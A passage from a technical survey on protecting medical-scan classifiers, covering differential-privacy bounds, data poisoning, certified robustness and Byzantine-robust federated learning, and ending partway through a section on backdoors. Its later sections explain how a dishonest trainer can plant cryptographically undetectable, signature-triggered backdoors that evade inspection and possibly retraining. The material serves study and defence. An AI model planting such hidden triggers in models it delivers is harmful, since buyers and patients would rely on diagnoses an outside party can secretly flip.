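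Clipping and noise make the model less accurate, especially on unusual patients, because clipping shrinks their large gradients the most. Sosnin and colleagues add that the hospital has to set its privacy parameters before training, and that private training can introduce discriminatory effects.

Privacy accounting tools often compute ε for adding or removing one record. Replacing a record is a removal plus an addition, which doubles ε when δ is 0. The bounds below use the ε for replacement, so a hospital may have to double its advertised ε before using them.

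Nothing that anyone computes from the finished model can increase ε. This is the post-processing property.

### Membership inference and reconstruction

Let T be the probability that an attacker answers "member" when a patient's record was in the training set, and F the probability that he does so when it was not. With δ = 0, the definition of differential privacy gives T ≤ e^ε · F. Applied to the answer "outsider", it gives 1 − F ≤ e^ε · (1 − T). Subtracting F from both sides of the first inequality, and 1 − T from both sides of the second, gives

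T − F ≤ (e^ε − 1) · F  and  T − F ≤ (e^ε − 1) · (1 − T)

Adding these and solving for T − F, which is the attacker's advantage, gives

T − F ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

The limit on the attacker's advantage is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and above 0.999 at ε = 8. No better bound is possible from ε alone, because a system that outputs whether a patient was in the data, and is correct with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), satisfies the definition and gives the attacker exactly this advantage. At ε = 1, its output would be correct 73% of the time. A positive δ adds 2δ/(e^ε + 1) to the limit.

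Even a large ε can limit attackers who rarely mistake outsiders for members. At ε = 8, an attacker who mislabels only one outsider in 10,000 can identify at most 30% of members. If the attacker never mislabels an outsider, F is 0 and T is at most δ. Setting δ = 0.00001 therefore rules out the earlier attack that identified 1% of the training patients with certainty, whatever the value of ε. These bounds assume that members and outsiders come from the same population, which is not the case in the game with several hospitals.

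A similar argument limits data reconstruction. Suppose the attacker knows every training record except one and wants to get within a distance η of it. Let κ be the best success rate he could achieve if the hospital had trained the model with a fixed stand-in record instead. The real record can raise the probability of any particular output by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ, so his success rate γ satisfies

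γ ≤ e^ε · κ + δ

If the missing scan is equally likely to be any of ten very different scans, κ is 0.1. At ε = 0.2, reconstruction then succeeds at most 12% of the time. The earlier calculation, which used only the membership advantage (at most 0.1 at this ε), allowed 19%. At ε = 3, the bound for ten scans exceeds 1 and so gives no guarantee. With a million equally likely scans, reconstruction succeeds at most 0.3% of the time even at ε = 8. When δ = 0, the bound is below 1 only if ε is below ln(1/κ), which is 2.3 for ten scans and 13.8 for a million.

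For a yes-or-no field such as smoking, κ is at least 1/2, so this bound is useless once ε exceeds 0.69. The membership bound, which also covers attribute inference, is more helpful in this case.

Private training also helps with deletion requests. If a patient withdraws her record, the existing model already has nearly the same distribution as one trained without it. Sosnin and colleagues note that this counts as approximate unlearning, though the loss of accuracy is often excessive.

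### Poisoned records

If a clinic alters k records, the clean training set becomes the poisoned one through k single-record changes. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so all k multiply it by at most e^(kε), a property called group privacy.

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used group privacy to limit poisoning. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the training algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise that the algorithm actually draws. He may add, delete or alter up to k records in total. A cost C measures how far the trained model is from what he wants, and he tries to minimise its average J over the noise. If C is never negative, then

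J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean)

The average of a non-negative cost C is the area under the curve of Pr[C > a] as a runs from zero upwards. Differential privacy limits the factor by which poisoning can lower the curve at every a, so it limits the fall in the average cost by the same factor. With ten poisoned records, at least 37% of the original average cost remains at ε = 0.1, but the guarantee falls to 0.005% at ε = 1. To cut the average cost tenfold, the attacker needs at least 24 records at ε = 0.1 and at least three at ε = 1.

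The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of cost. Suppose privately trained models find the tumour on a certain scan 95% of the time, averaged over the training noise. If C is 1 when the model finds the tumour and 0 when it misses, the theorem guarantees a detection rate of at least 35% after ten records are poisoned at ε = 0.1. The hospital can instead bound the miss rate, which starts at 5% and can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε), or about 2.7. This keeps the miss rate below 14% and the detection rate above 86%. Ma and colleagues cover this case with a second version of their theorem, for costs that are never positive.

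With a positive δ, the guarantee can disappear. In the first calculation, where δ = 0.00001, the lower bound on the detection rate falls to zero at 93 poisoned records. With δ = 0, the bound would be tiny but never zero.

Group privacy can also give a joint guarantee against a poisoning clinic and an evading client. Whether some change of up to r per pixel can fool a model on a given scan is a property of the model, so the same factor applies to its probability. Suppose the client could fool models trained on clean data on 10% of scans, averaged over the training noise. If the clinic alters ten records at ε = 0.1, the client can fool the resulting models on at most 27% of scans. This bound holds even if the two attackers agreed on a trigger in advance, provided the trigger changes each pixel by at most r. But the bound exceeds 100%, and so guarantees nothing, once the clinic alters 24 records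 at ε = 0.1, three at ε = 1 or one at ε = 3.

Ma and colleagues also built attacks on private versions of logistic and ridge regression. Their attacks pick k influential records, then repeatedly adjust them to lower the attacker's expected cost. One experiment used data on 310 orthopaedic patients, with ε = 0.1. The attacker wanted the classifier to label a cluster of ten patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. Poisoning up to 100 records brought the average loss on those false labels below that of a coin toss. The theorem could not have ruled this out, because for 100 records its bound allows the attacker's cost to fall by a factor of e^(−10), which is less than 0.0001. In a test on 317 artificial data points, also at ε = 0.1, poisoning ten had little effect.

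The attacks never did as much damage as the theorem allowed. Ma and colleagues suggest that better attacks might exist, or that a proof that used the details of the learning algorithm might give a tighter bound. Clipping or noise, which are parts of private training, may also help against particular attacks even without a useful ε. Sosnin and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues (2020) for such targeted defences, but warn that they may not work against new attacks.

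### Pixels instead of patients

The inequality behind differential privacy applies to any randomised computation, and the "records" need not be people. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats one image as the database and its pixels as the records. Its method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network, then averages each label's score over many draws of the noise.

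The noise is large enough that, for every change to the image up to a chosen size L, the average score of each label changes by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. Suppose δ = 0, ε = 0.5, and the average scores are 0.80 for "tumour" and 0.20 for "no tumour". After any allowed change, "tumour" scores at least 0.80/e^0.5, or 0.49, and "no tumour" scores at most 0.20 · e^0.5, or 0.33. The label cannot change. In general, PixelDP certifies the top label if

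top score > e^(2ε) · (highest other score) + (1 + e^ε) · δ

The factor is e^(2ε) because the attacker may lower one score and raise the other. At ε = 1, the scan in the example would get no certificate. Group privacy applies here too, so an attack twice as large doubles ε for the same noise.

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP with a large network on ImageNet. With protection built for l₂ changes of 0.1, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. The network classified about 59% of images correctly with a certificate for l₂ changes below 0.09. Certifying a prediction typically took 300 noisy runs and 42 times as long as a single run.

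The later bound of Cohen and colleagues certifies much larger radii for the same noise. In the earlier smoothing example, it gives a radius of 0.50, while PixelDP's condition gives about 0.14 even with the best choice of ε and δ.

PixelDP certifies predictions against small changes to test inputs, while private training protects the training data, and neither guarantee implies the other. If the hospital fixed a model's parameters before seeing any patient, the model would have ε = 0 for the training data, but a tiny change to a scan could still flip its answer. A PixelDP network can also memorise patients' records if its training is not private. The two uses can need very different parameters. Lecuyer and colleagues used δ = 0.05 for PixelDP, where it does little harm because it can shift an average score by at most 0.05. In private training, the same δ would allow a system that publishes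 each patient's record with probability 5%.

### One model with both guarantees

Adversarial training can conflict with privacy, because adversarial examples made from the training data can leak information about the originals. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, by Phan, Thai and colleagues (2019), presents StoBatch, a method that addresses this by adding noise to the training inputs and a hidden layer, then generating adversarial examples from the noisy inputs. By the post-processing property, these examples should cause no additional privacy loss. StoBatch draws the noise once and keeps the batches fixed, so that ε does not grow with the number of training steps. At test time, it adds fresh noise in the same two places to provide certificates like PixelDP's.

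On CIFAR-10, Phan and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 42.6% against l∞ changes of several sizes. This is surprisingly high, given that their largest change, 64/255 with pixel values between 0 and 1, is eight times the largest l∞ radius that Jiang and colleagues certified on CIFAR-10 without a privacy guarantee.

The privacy proof may also have a flaw, because the algorithm as printed appears to add the same noise vector to every training image. If so, subtracting one noisy image from another would cancel the noise exactly, so the noisy batch would lack the differential privacy that the proof requires. Drawing noise independently for each image would avoid this problem.

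Wu and colleagues' simpler method, DP-CERT, changes the standard private training algorithm very little. For each training image, it makes several copies with Gaussian noise and averages their gradients with the original's before clipping. One patient can therefore still move the sum by at most C, however many copies there are. If the hospital clipped the gradients of four copies and the original separately, she could move it by 5C. After training, the hospital applies randomized smoothing to each scan, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it uses only the finished model.

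Wu and colleagues compared networks at ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on unaltered images without smoothing, then the certified accuracy for l₂ changes up to 0.25 with smoothing noise of σ = 0.25. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% / 83.6% | 89.3% / 55.5% | 94.8% / 9.5% |
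| Private only | 98.1% / 88.3% | 85.9% / 53.2% | 89.7% / 3.3% |
| Private, with noisy copies (DP-CERT) | 98.1% / 95.7% | 84.8% / 75.8% | 87.6% / 41.8% |

Private training alone raised certified accuracy slightly on MNIST and lowered it on the other two datasets. Adding noisy copies helped on all three and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most about two points. Generating the copies by searching for damaging changes took much more computation and did little better, so Wu and colleagues recommend plain Gaussian noise.

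The table does not show how much privacy lowers certified accuracy, because it includes no network trained on noisy copies without privacy. The CIFAR-10 network also started from a model trained on ImageNet, and ε does not cover those photographs. Wu and colleagues report up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of TransDenoiser, an earlier method with both guarantees, but they copied TransDenoiser's results from its paper, and the two methods use different pre-trained networks.

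DP-CERT gives a joint guarantee against a membership attacker and an evader. The membership attacker only reads the model, so he can't invalidate a certificate, and the evader acts after training, so he can't increase ε. Both guarantees hold even if the attackers share everything they see, because the privacy bound covers anything computed from the model and the certificates cover every change within the radius, whatever the evader knows. Defending against this pair is much easier than defending against a poisoner and an evader, who can both push the same prediction towards the wrong label.

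### Populations and copied models

Differential privacy cannot hide a property of the whole training set without destroying most of what the model learns. In the earlier smoking example, the training sets from the 40% and 60% populations differ in about 2,000 of their 10,000 records, so group privacy allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of up to e^(2,000ε). Limiting that factor to e would require ε = 0.0005. A published count of smokers would then need noise with a standard deviation of about 2,800, more than the difference of 2,000 it is meant to hide, and the hospital could no longer use the count to estimate how many patients smoke.

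Researchers have defined distribution privacy for database queries, where calibrated noise makes the answers from two populations hard to tell apart. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan say that adapting it to machine learning is an open problem.

Differential privacy also doesn't protect against model extraction, because nothing in its definition makes a rival's copy less accurate. The defences that Duddu, Szyller and Asokan list for this attack help the owner prove that a model is a copy. Watermarking trains the model to give unusual answers to chosen inputs, which a copy may reproduce. Fingerprinting looks for similarities between the original model and the suspected copy after both have been trained.

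### Which values of epsilon are useful

The table lists the values of the bounds for δ = 0. The reconstruction column assumes that the attacker would succeed one time in a million without the patient's record. The last two columns give the largest factor by which altered records can raise the probability of a harmful outcome, such as a missed tumour.

| ε | Membership advantage | Reconstruction | One altered record | Ten altered records |
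|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 20 in a million | 20 | 10¹³ |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.3% | 3,000 | Over 10³⁴ |

The experiments above cover much of this range. Ma and colleagues mostly used ε = 0.1, but on regression models much simpler than an image classifier. Phan and colleagues used values of 0.2 and above, including 2 on CIFAR-10. DP-CERT's ε of 3 gives a strong bound on reconstruction, but allows a membership advantage of 0.91 and gives almost no protection against poisoning. If that ε covers only adding or removing a record, the ε for replacing one is roughly 6, and one altered record could multiply the risk by about 400.

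Real attackers may achieve much less than differential privacy allows, and Sosnin and colleagues note that audits have found such a gap. A model with ε = 8 may therefore resist every known membership attack.

A hospital that wants a proof against several attacks has to choose ε for the attack that requires the smallest value. To ensure that ten altered records can at most double the probability of a missed tumour, it needs ε below 0.07. To limit membership advantage to at most 0.1, it can use ε = 0.2. If it worried only about reconstruction of scans that are very hard to guess, it could use ε = 8.

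## Dishonest participants and a curious server in federated learning

The defences so far assume that one hospital holds all the records. Some of the forty clinics may refuse to send scans to anyone, or the law may forbid it. In federated learning, the clinics keep their records and train a shared model together. Each round goes like this:

1. The hospital's server sends the current parameters to every clinic.
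2. Each clinic computes an average gradient on a batch of its own records and sends it to the server.
3. The server averages the forty gradients and updates the parameters.

A dishonest clinic can send any numbers it likes in step 2. Researchers call such participants Byzantine, a term from distributed computing. The server may be honest-but-curious, and the gradients it receives can reveal a lot about the records behind them. Filtering out strange updates limits the damage dishonest clinics can do, and adding noise to the updates limits what the server learns, but the noise makes the filtering harder.

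### Both requirements in one run

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) defines both requirements for the same training run. There are n clinics with m records each. Up to f of the clinics are dishonest, and the server does not know which. Let L_H(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on the honest clinics' records.

- Robustness: whichever f clinics are dishonest and whatever they send, the final model θ̂ satisfies E[L_H(θ̂)] − min L_H ≤ ρ.
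- Distributed differential privacy: for every honest clinic, the full transcript of its messages with the server is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to that clinic's records.

An algorithm that meets both gives a joint guarantee against the dishonest clinics and the curious server. No algorithm can be robust if at least half the clinics are dishonest, because the server could not distinguish the honest clinics from the dishonest ones.

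The robustness requirement covers only the average loss on honest records, so a small ρ does not rule out backdoors. A backdoor triggered by a white square barely affects this average, because honest clinics have no scans with the square.

### A trimmed mean over five updates

Suppose five clinics train a model with a single parameter. Four honest clinics send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and a dishonest one sends −20. The plain average is −3.08, so one clinic has reversed the direction of training. No fixed weighting of the updates would prevent this, because the dishonest clinic can always send a more negative number.

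A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Here it discards −20 and 1.3 and returns 1.1, close to the honest average of 1.15. If the dishonest clinic sends a huge positive number instead, the result is 1.2. The result stays between 1.1 and 1.2 whatever the clinic sends.

If each honest clinic adds random noise for privacy, the four updates might become −2.1, 1.5, 3.4 and 0.7. Their average is 0.875, so most of the noise has cancelled. But the dishonest clinic can now move the trimmed mean anywhere between 0.03 and 1.87, a range eighteen times as wide as before. This is because the noise spreads out the honest updates, and the filter can detect a hostile update only if it lies outside their spread.

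### Why large models make it worse

With more parameters, the problem grows. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, studied filters that come with a proof of the following kind. The filter works if the honest updates vary little compared with the length of the true gradient g:

√(V + d·s²) / ‖g‖ ≤ k

V is the variance from drawing random batches, d is the number of parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the privacy noise on each parameter. The constant k depends on the filter. For minimum-diameter averaging, which keeps the n − f updates closest together, k is (n − f)/(√8 · f).

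Clipping caps ‖g‖, but the noise term d·s² grows with the number of parameters, d. A clinic can reduce s by using larger batches, because each record then has less influence on the average. To offset the growth in d, the batch size must grow like √d. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues put the necessary batch at over 5,000 records, leaving out constants. With the constants included, 4 of 40 clinics dishonest, and ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 for each step, the condition requires about 17,000 scans per clinic at every step. The trimmed mean does worse for large models. For a fixed batch size, the share of dishonest clinics it can tolerate shrinks like 1/d, compared with 1/√d for minimum-diameter averaging.

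Guerraoui and colleagues tested this on a model with only 69 parameters that detects phishing websites. Five of the eleven participants were dishonest. In one attack, each of them sent the average of the honest updates minus 1.5 standard deviations in every coordinate, which keeps the hostile update within the spread of the honest ones. With batches of 50, training worked well under either the attacks or the privacy noise alone, but noticeably worse under both. Training needed batches of 500 to work well under both, while batches of 10 were enough without attacks or noise.

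The condition on k is sufficient for a filter to work, but nobody has shown that it is necessary, so training might still succeed when the condition is violated. Allouah and colleagues later called the underlying criterion too restrictive. The experiment is better evidence of a conflict than the condition, but only for one small model.

### A lower bound with three terms

Allouah and colleagues asked what the two requirements cost whichever filter the server uses. They proved a lower bound for a simple task, estimating the average of all the honest clinics' records, which are vectors of d numbers. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is

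ρ ≥ d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

G measures how much the honest clinics' gradients differ from one another. The terms are the penalties that come from privacy, from requiring both privacy and protection against dishonest clinics, and from the dishonest clinics themselves.

**Privacy.** The first term applies even if every clinic is honest. For a trusted curator holding all nm records, the term would be d/(ε²n²m²), which is n times smaller, because the curator adds noise once while the clinics each add their own. The proof gives all n clinics a copy of the same dataset. The algorithm then queries that dataset n times, which weakens its privacy from ε to roughly ε√n. A known lower bound for a single private dataset is d/(ε²m²), and replacing ε with ε√n gives the first term. The proof needs a very small ε, below about 0.011 for forty clinics with 1,000 records each, although Allouah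 and colleagues say a looser version of the bound avoids this restriction.

The third term, which comes from dishonest clinics, applies even without privacy. Suppose four clinics report an average of 1 and the fifth reports −1. The fifth may be lying, in which case the right answer is 1. Or it may be honest but have unusual patients, while one of the other four is lying. The right answer is then the average of 1, 1, 1 and −1, which is 0.5. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. More records per clinic would not reduce this error. It disappears only if honest clinics have similar data, because then a clinic that differs must be lying.

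The middle term comes from dishonest participants and privacy together. To derive it, the proof gives one clinic an arbitrary private dataset of values −1 and 1. Of the other clinics, f hold only −1 and the rest hold only 1. The algorithm cannot tell which clinics are honest, so its answer must suit several possible honest groups, each including the private clinic. Allouah and colleagues conclude that the answer must estimate the private clinic's average with an error of at most about ρ(n − f)/(f + 1). Differential privacy limits how accurate such an estimate can be, and this limit gives the middle term.

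The last step of the printed proof has a gap. It relies on an inequality with a slack of 4(f + 1)/(n − f), which is so large that any guess between −1 and 1 satisfies the inequality. The proof uses the third term, with G at least 1, to remove the slack. But the theorem also assumes that ρ is at most (f + 1)/(100(n − f)). With five clinics, one of them dishonest, ρ can be at most 0.005, while the third term requires it to be at least 0.021, so no algorithm meets both conditions.

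The three-term formula still holds when εm is at least 1, because the middle term is then no larger than the third. The argument does not show that imposing both requirements together adds error when the clinics' data are alike, which is the case where the middle term would matter most.

### An algorithm that matches the bound

Allouah and colleagues also give an algorithm whose error has the same three terms, up to a logarithmic factor. Each clinic clips its gradients, averages them, adds Gaussian noise, and sends a running average of its noisy gradients over time. The running average smooths out some of the noise before the server filters the updates. The server then does the following:

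1. It considers every possible group of n − f clinics.
2. For each group, it finds the direction in which the group's updates vary most.
3. It picks the group for which this largest variance is smallest, and averages that group's updates.

This filter handles privacy noise better because it checks one direction at a time. Independent noise spreads evenly over all d directions, so its total variance is d·s², but with many clinics its variance in any one direction is far smaller. A hostile update has to push in some direction to do damage, and it stands out in that direction. The proofs for the trimmed mean and the median sum the variance over all directions, which multiplies the middle term by d.

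For four dishonest clinics and a model with a million parameters, the proved error in the middle term is four times the first term with a trimmed mean. With the new filter, the middle term is f/d times the first, which is negligible in this case. In theory, then, if the error from privacy alone is acceptable, the new filter keeps the error acceptable when robustness is added.

The drawback is the number of groups to check in step 1 of every round, which is 91,390 with 4 dishonest clinics out of 40 and about 850 million with 10. The matching guarantee also requires a strongly convex loss, one with a single bowl-shaped minimum. For other losses, including those of neural networks, Allouah and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small.

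### With one trusted curator, each property gives the other

Much of this conflict disappears if the clinics trust one curator with their raw records, so that only the published result needs protection. In that setting, researchers can convert a robust algorithm into a private one, and vice versa.

Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, convert robustness into privacy with a method called the inverse-sensitivity mechanism. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the median tumour size, in whole millimetres from 0 to 100. For each possible answer t, it counts k(t), the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make the median equal t. It then publishes t with probability proportional to

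e^(−ε·k(t)/2)

Changing one patient's record changes each k(t) by at most 1, so each weight and the total of the weights change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is differential privacy with δ = 0.

The answer is accurate because the median is robust. With ε = 1, the true median has weight 1, while an answer that requires changing 40 records has weight e^(−20), or about two in a billion. All such answers together have a probability below one in a million. If changing 40 records can't move the median by more than 1 mm, the published answer is almost certainly within 1 mm of the true median.

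A robust algorithm does not by itself guarantee privacy. The median resists outliers, but publishing its exact value can reveal the record in the middle. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) explains more generally that privacy has to protect ordinary records as well as outliers and must hold for every dataset, while robustness makes sense only for data from a well-behaved population.

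The opposite conversion relies on group privacy, as the earlier poisoning bound does. Altering k records can multiply the probability β of a bad answer by at most e^(kε). Georgiev and Hopkins observed in *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022) that if β is small enough, this bound protects against corruption of a constant fraction of the data. At ε = 1, withstanding changes to 1% of 10,000 records would require β to be well below e^(−100).

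Asi and colleagues show that privacy and robustness are essentially equivalent for problems with few parameters. Up to logarithmic factors, the best error under ε-differential privacy matches the best error when an attacker can corrupt about 1/ε records. The number of possible wrong answers grows exponentially with the number of parameters d, so their conversion of a robust algorithm into a private one works only if the robust algorithm can withstand about d/ε corrupted records.

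Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, independently found the same conversion and showed that it can be close to optimal with many parameters too. They also made it fast for some problems, where counting k(t) directly would take far too long. For example, to estimate the mean of a normal distribution in 100 dimensions to within 0.1, their method needs on the order of 10,000 records for accuracy and another 1,000 for privacy at ε = 1, ignoring logarithmic factors and a smaller term. The same algorithm tolerates corrupted records, with the error growing by roughly η when a fraction η of them are corrupt. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) shows that the conversion also works for properties of the collected records themselves, such as the average over the patients in the dataset.

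### Why the conversion does not help the clinics

The curator can inspect the records before adding noise, and needs to add it only once. The hospital has to see every record to compute k(t). In federated learning with a curious server, each clinic adds noise before anyone else sees its update, so the server has to filter updates that are already noisy.

The opposite conversion, from privacy to robustness, fails too. Group privacy limits what an attacker can achieve by changing records that then pass through the private algorithm, but a dishonest clinic can skip the algorithm and send the server any message directly. The honest clinics' privacy guarantees limit how much their own records affect their own messages, not how much the dishonest clinic's message affects the model. Dishonest clinics would be much less dangerous if they could only forge records and then had to add noise like everyone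 else. Allouah and colleagues cite a result by Li and colleagues that, in this case, the loss in accuracy from local privacy is separate from the loss from robustness.

### Secret noise that cancels

The clinics can recover much of the lost accuracy without trusting the server. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) assumes only that each pair of clinics shares a secret random seed, which they can agree on once through encrypted messages. In each round, both clinics use the seed to generate the same noise, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

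Suppose clinics A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A and B share the noise 5, A and C share −3, and B and C share 4. In each pair, the clinic whose letter comes first adds the noise and the other subtracts it. A sends 1.0 + 5 − 3 = 3.0, B sends 1.1 − 5 + 4 = 0.1, and C sends 1.2 + 3 − 4 = 0.2. The messages hide the individual updates, but both the messages and the updates average 1.1.

Dishonest clinics complicate this partly because the server has to filter the messages instead of simply adding them up. When it gives one message less weight than another, their shared noise doesn't fully cancel. The algorithm, CafCor, therefore uses a filter that tolerates noise in many directions, like the earlier one, but runs much faster. It finds the direction in which the messages vary most, reduces the weight of the clinics furthest out in that direction, and repeats this at most 2f times.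 The earlier filter had to check every group.

Second, dishonest clinics can tell the server their seeds. The server can then subtract all the noise they share with honest clinics. The noise that honest clinics share with each other cancels when the server adds up their messages, so the server would learn the exact total of their data. Each honest clinic therefore also adds a little independent noise, with a variance about n times smaller than it would need without shared seeds. If even one dishonest clinic keeps its seeds secret, the server cannot remove the noise that honest clinics share with that clinic, so they can leave out the independent noise.

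The table compares the error due to privacy, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε measures privacy for a clinic's entire dataset instead of one record, so these errors are not comparable with those in the three-term bound. The last column gives each error as a multiple of the error with a trusted curator.

| Arrangement | Privacy cost | 40 clinics, 4 dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted curator | d/(n²ε²) | 1 |
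| Shared seeds, CafCor | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 5 |
| Each clinic adds only its own noise | d/(nε²) | 40 |
| Shared seeds, trimmed mean | fd/(nε²) | 160 |

CafCor's figure holds even if all the dishonest clinics collude with the server. It matches the trusted curator's when no clinics are dishonest, and its advantage over independent noise shrinks as the number of dishonest clinics grows. If CafCor used a trimmed mean instead of its filter, shared seeds would make the result worse. Shared seeds don't reduce the error caused by differences between clinics, (f/n) · G², because the server still can't tell an unusual clinic from a lying one. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm with shared seeds could do better than CafCor.

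The tests of CafCor used 100 participants on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. With 5 dishonest participants who did not collude with the server, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as ordinary training with a trusted server and no attackers. When the dishonest participants colluded with the server, accuracy fell by 8 points on MNIST and barely changed on Fashion-MNIST. When participants relied only on their own independent noise, accuracy stayed near or below 30%.

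These results support the ranking in the table, but the privacy guarantees behind them are very weak, with ε between 26 and 40. The large values are partly explained by the fact that protecting a participant's whole dataset is harder than protecting one record. Still, at ε = 26.4 the definition allows a participant's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 300 billion. The experiments do not show that CafCor is accurate at an ε small enough to give the clinics a meaningful guarantee.

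Encryption can also reduce how much clinics have to trust the server. With secure aggregation, the server learns only the total of the updates, so it can't study any one clinic's gradient. But filters need to compare individual updates, and operations such as taking a median require a lot of computation on encrypted data. The published total can also leak information about patients unless someone adds noise to it. Gu and colleagues combined secure aggregation with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a clinic prove that its update follows the rules without revealing the update. Allouah and colleagues object that this method is computationally heavy and that Gu and colleagues do not quantify the loss of accuracy.

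CafCor avoids that computation, but it relies on the server to run the filter correctly. A malicious server could skip the filter and publish any model.

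## When whoever trains the model is the attacker

The defences so far rely on the hospital or honest clinics to train the model. Suppose the hospital buys a trained scan classifier from an outside company. The hospital can test the classifier on its own labelled scans, but a dishonest company can deliver a model that passes the test and still misreads any scan once a secret change is made to it. The company could then sell insurance fraudsters the method for making that change.

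Most of the earlier guarantees apply only to models produced by a specified training procedure. If the company trains all 50 voters, it can plant the same trigger in each, so Deep Partition Aggregation offers no protection. The hospital also cannot confirm ε by examining the model, because a private and a non-private algorithm can produce identical weights.

As with poisoned training data, the certificates that the hospital computes on the delivered model remain true, but the label they certify may be wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's answers on every input close to a chosen one without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. If the company corrupts the answers around one patient's scan in this way, randomized smoothing will certify the wrong diagnosis.

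### Undetectability as a game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a buyer could at least find out that a model has a backdoor. In their definition, the dishonest trainer produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that the classifier's label flips. The game goes like this:

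1. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads it trains a classifier honestly, and on tails it uses the dishonest procedure.
2. An inspector examines the classifier. He knows both procedures but not the key.
3. The inspector guesses the coin.

Here the defender guesses whether the model has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every inspector with limited computing time has a negligible advantage. Limited time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter n, such as the key length, and a negligible advantage shrinks faster than one over any power of n. Like the attackers earlier, an inspector can be black-box (can only query the model) or white-box (can also see its weights).

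The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. Like much of cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. It needs no other assumption. The trigger is a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A 512-bit signature and one bit for the desired label could fit into the lowest bits of 513 of them, without changing any by more than 1/255.

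Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. A fraudster who buys a thousand altered scans still can't work out how to alter another. But an inspector who reads the weights may notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

The white-box theorem removes that weakness but covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer of cosine units. Training sets the weights into that layer at random and learns only the output weights. The dishonest trainer replaces the random weights with ones that hide a pattern. Detecting the pattern is as hard as certain problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use these problems to build encryption that is expected to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove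 a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

The white-box trigger is easier to steal because it is the same small change for every input. Anyone who sees a scan before and after the change can subtract one from the other and add the difference to other scans.

### What inspection can and cannot verify

Suppose the honest procedure produces perfectly robust classifiers, and the hospital has a fast, sound program for certifying that small changes to a scan can't flip its label. If the company delivers a backdoored classifier whose trigger works on every scan, the program can't certify any of them, because it is sound. If the program certified even 1% of scans on honest classifiers, an inspector could almost always tell the two kinds of classifier apart by running it on 1,000 scans. A white-box undetectable backdoor makes this impossible,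 so the program must certify almost no scans on honest classifiers either.

This argument does not rule out all certification of delivered models. Randomized smoothing avoids it by certifying a vote over noisy copies of the input instead of the delivered classifier. The same reasoning also limits backdoors. If no efficient inspector could distinguish a backdoored network from the certified networks of Jiang and colleagues, the backdoored network would have to receive about as many certificates as theirs. No trigger within the certified radii could then work on the certified images, though a larger one could.

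The hospital could ask for a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. In the white-box construction, the company does this and cheats only when it draws the random numbers, so the proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the hospital would have to supply the random numbers itself or generate them jointly with the company. It would also have to know which algorithm to ask for, and it may have hired the company because it lacks that knowledge.

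Training the delivered model further may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn any neural network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs but has weights that gradient descent never changes. This can preserve a signature backdoor, although anyone who checked would find a gradient of exactly zero suspicious. Whether white-box undetectable backdoors can survive further training is an open question. Smoothing removes triggers that are small compared with its noise, but a company that knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

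### Raising the alarm on a single scan

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The hospital doesn't have to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, only whether the scan in front of it sets one off. Their game has five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a population of scans and an honest classifier f from a known class F.
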